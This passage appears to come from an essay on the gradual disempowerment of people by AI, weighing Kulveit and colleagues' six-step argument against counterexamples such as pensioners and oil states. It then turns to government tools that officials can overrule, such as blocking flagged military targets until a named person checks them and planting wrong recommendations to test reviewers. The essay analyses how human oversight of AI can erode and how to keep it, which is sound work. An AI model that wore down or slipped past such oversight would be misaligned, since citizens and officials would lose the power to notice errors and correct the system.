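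None of the six steps depends on speed, and the process could take five years or fifty. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive it, since a firm that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that doesn't. If they are right, slow institutions aren't the underlying problem, and some remedies for slowness could make it worse. When an office hands its decisions to AI because its officials can't keep up, it also removes some people who might have refused an order, leaked a document or noticed that something was wrong.

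Retired people are a good counterexample to the third step. They do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are very careful not to upset them, because they vote. So political influence doesn't have to come from being economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote in states whose soldiers, police and officials are still human, and that nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly any voter was needed for anything. Oil wealth is a rough comparison. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, while several Gulf monarchies live on oil and give their citizens little say. That suggests the argument is weaker for countries that already have strong institutions, which is a reason to strengthen them early.

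Another reply, from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that the gradual scenarios all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people slowly lose power. But people who were losing their jobs and influence would presumably object while they still had votes, and might slow the process down. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that profit from AI to spend heavily on persuading them not to object. There is little evidence for either view, since the process has barely begun.

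Rulers may also find AI less useful than they hope. Dictators have usually had to choose between capable officials, who might betray them, and loyal ones, who govern badly. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that they could use AI to avoid this choice, either by watching officials more closely or by replacing them. Either use would support the fear that states will need people less. But Farrell and Shalizi note that a repressive state has poor data on dissent, because people who fear punishment hide what they think, so its AI may miss the unrest that rulers most want to predict.

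The argument seems strong as a warning but weaker as a forecast. It also reveals a gap in the case for faster correction, because whether a policy has failed depends on whose standards are used. A government that corrected itself ten times a day towards goals its citizens didn't share would be efficient but no better for them. Slower progress would give people more elections in which to notice what was happening, but they would still need some power to respond.

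### Tools that people can overrule

*How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (Farrell, 2026) contrasts two groups who want to use AI to improve bureaucracy but have different aims. DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal government, assumed that officials should answer mainly to the people at the top. A tool that reports every departure from instructions suits that aim. Other reformers want to free officials to respond to the public, so they need a tool that lets an official depart from the AI's advice and record why. Those records also provide evidence that the advice was wrong.

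The safest tools are probably those designed to flag reasons to stop. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare military targets automatically with public sources such as Google Maps, which might have shown the school in Minab. A warning alone isn't enough, since officials in that case ignored several. The software could block each flagged target until a named person had checked recent images and signed for it. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets a day and each check took two hours, about 13 analysts would be needed on eight-hour shifts. The other 950 targets could go ahead as quickly as before, though the check would depend on the accuracy of the public maps.

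People affected by a government decision need their own AI tools. Someone refused a disability benefit could use AI to find out which criterion they failed, what evidence would change the result and how to appeal. This works only if the agency must publish its reasons and a human official can reverse the decision. Caputo (2025) warns that delegating to AI can undermine the legitimacy of governance, even when the aim is to govern AI.

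A right to overrule AI can also weaken from disuse. If reviewers accept 99% of its recommendations, the AI may be excellent or the reviewers may have stopped reading. An agency can find out by planting, say, 100 wrong recommendations among the real ones. If reviewers catch only 40, the agency knows they are missing most errors, and it could give them more time or fewer cases. It also has to keep enough people who know how to do the work themselves, because officials who can't run the benefits office without the AI can't easily switch it off.
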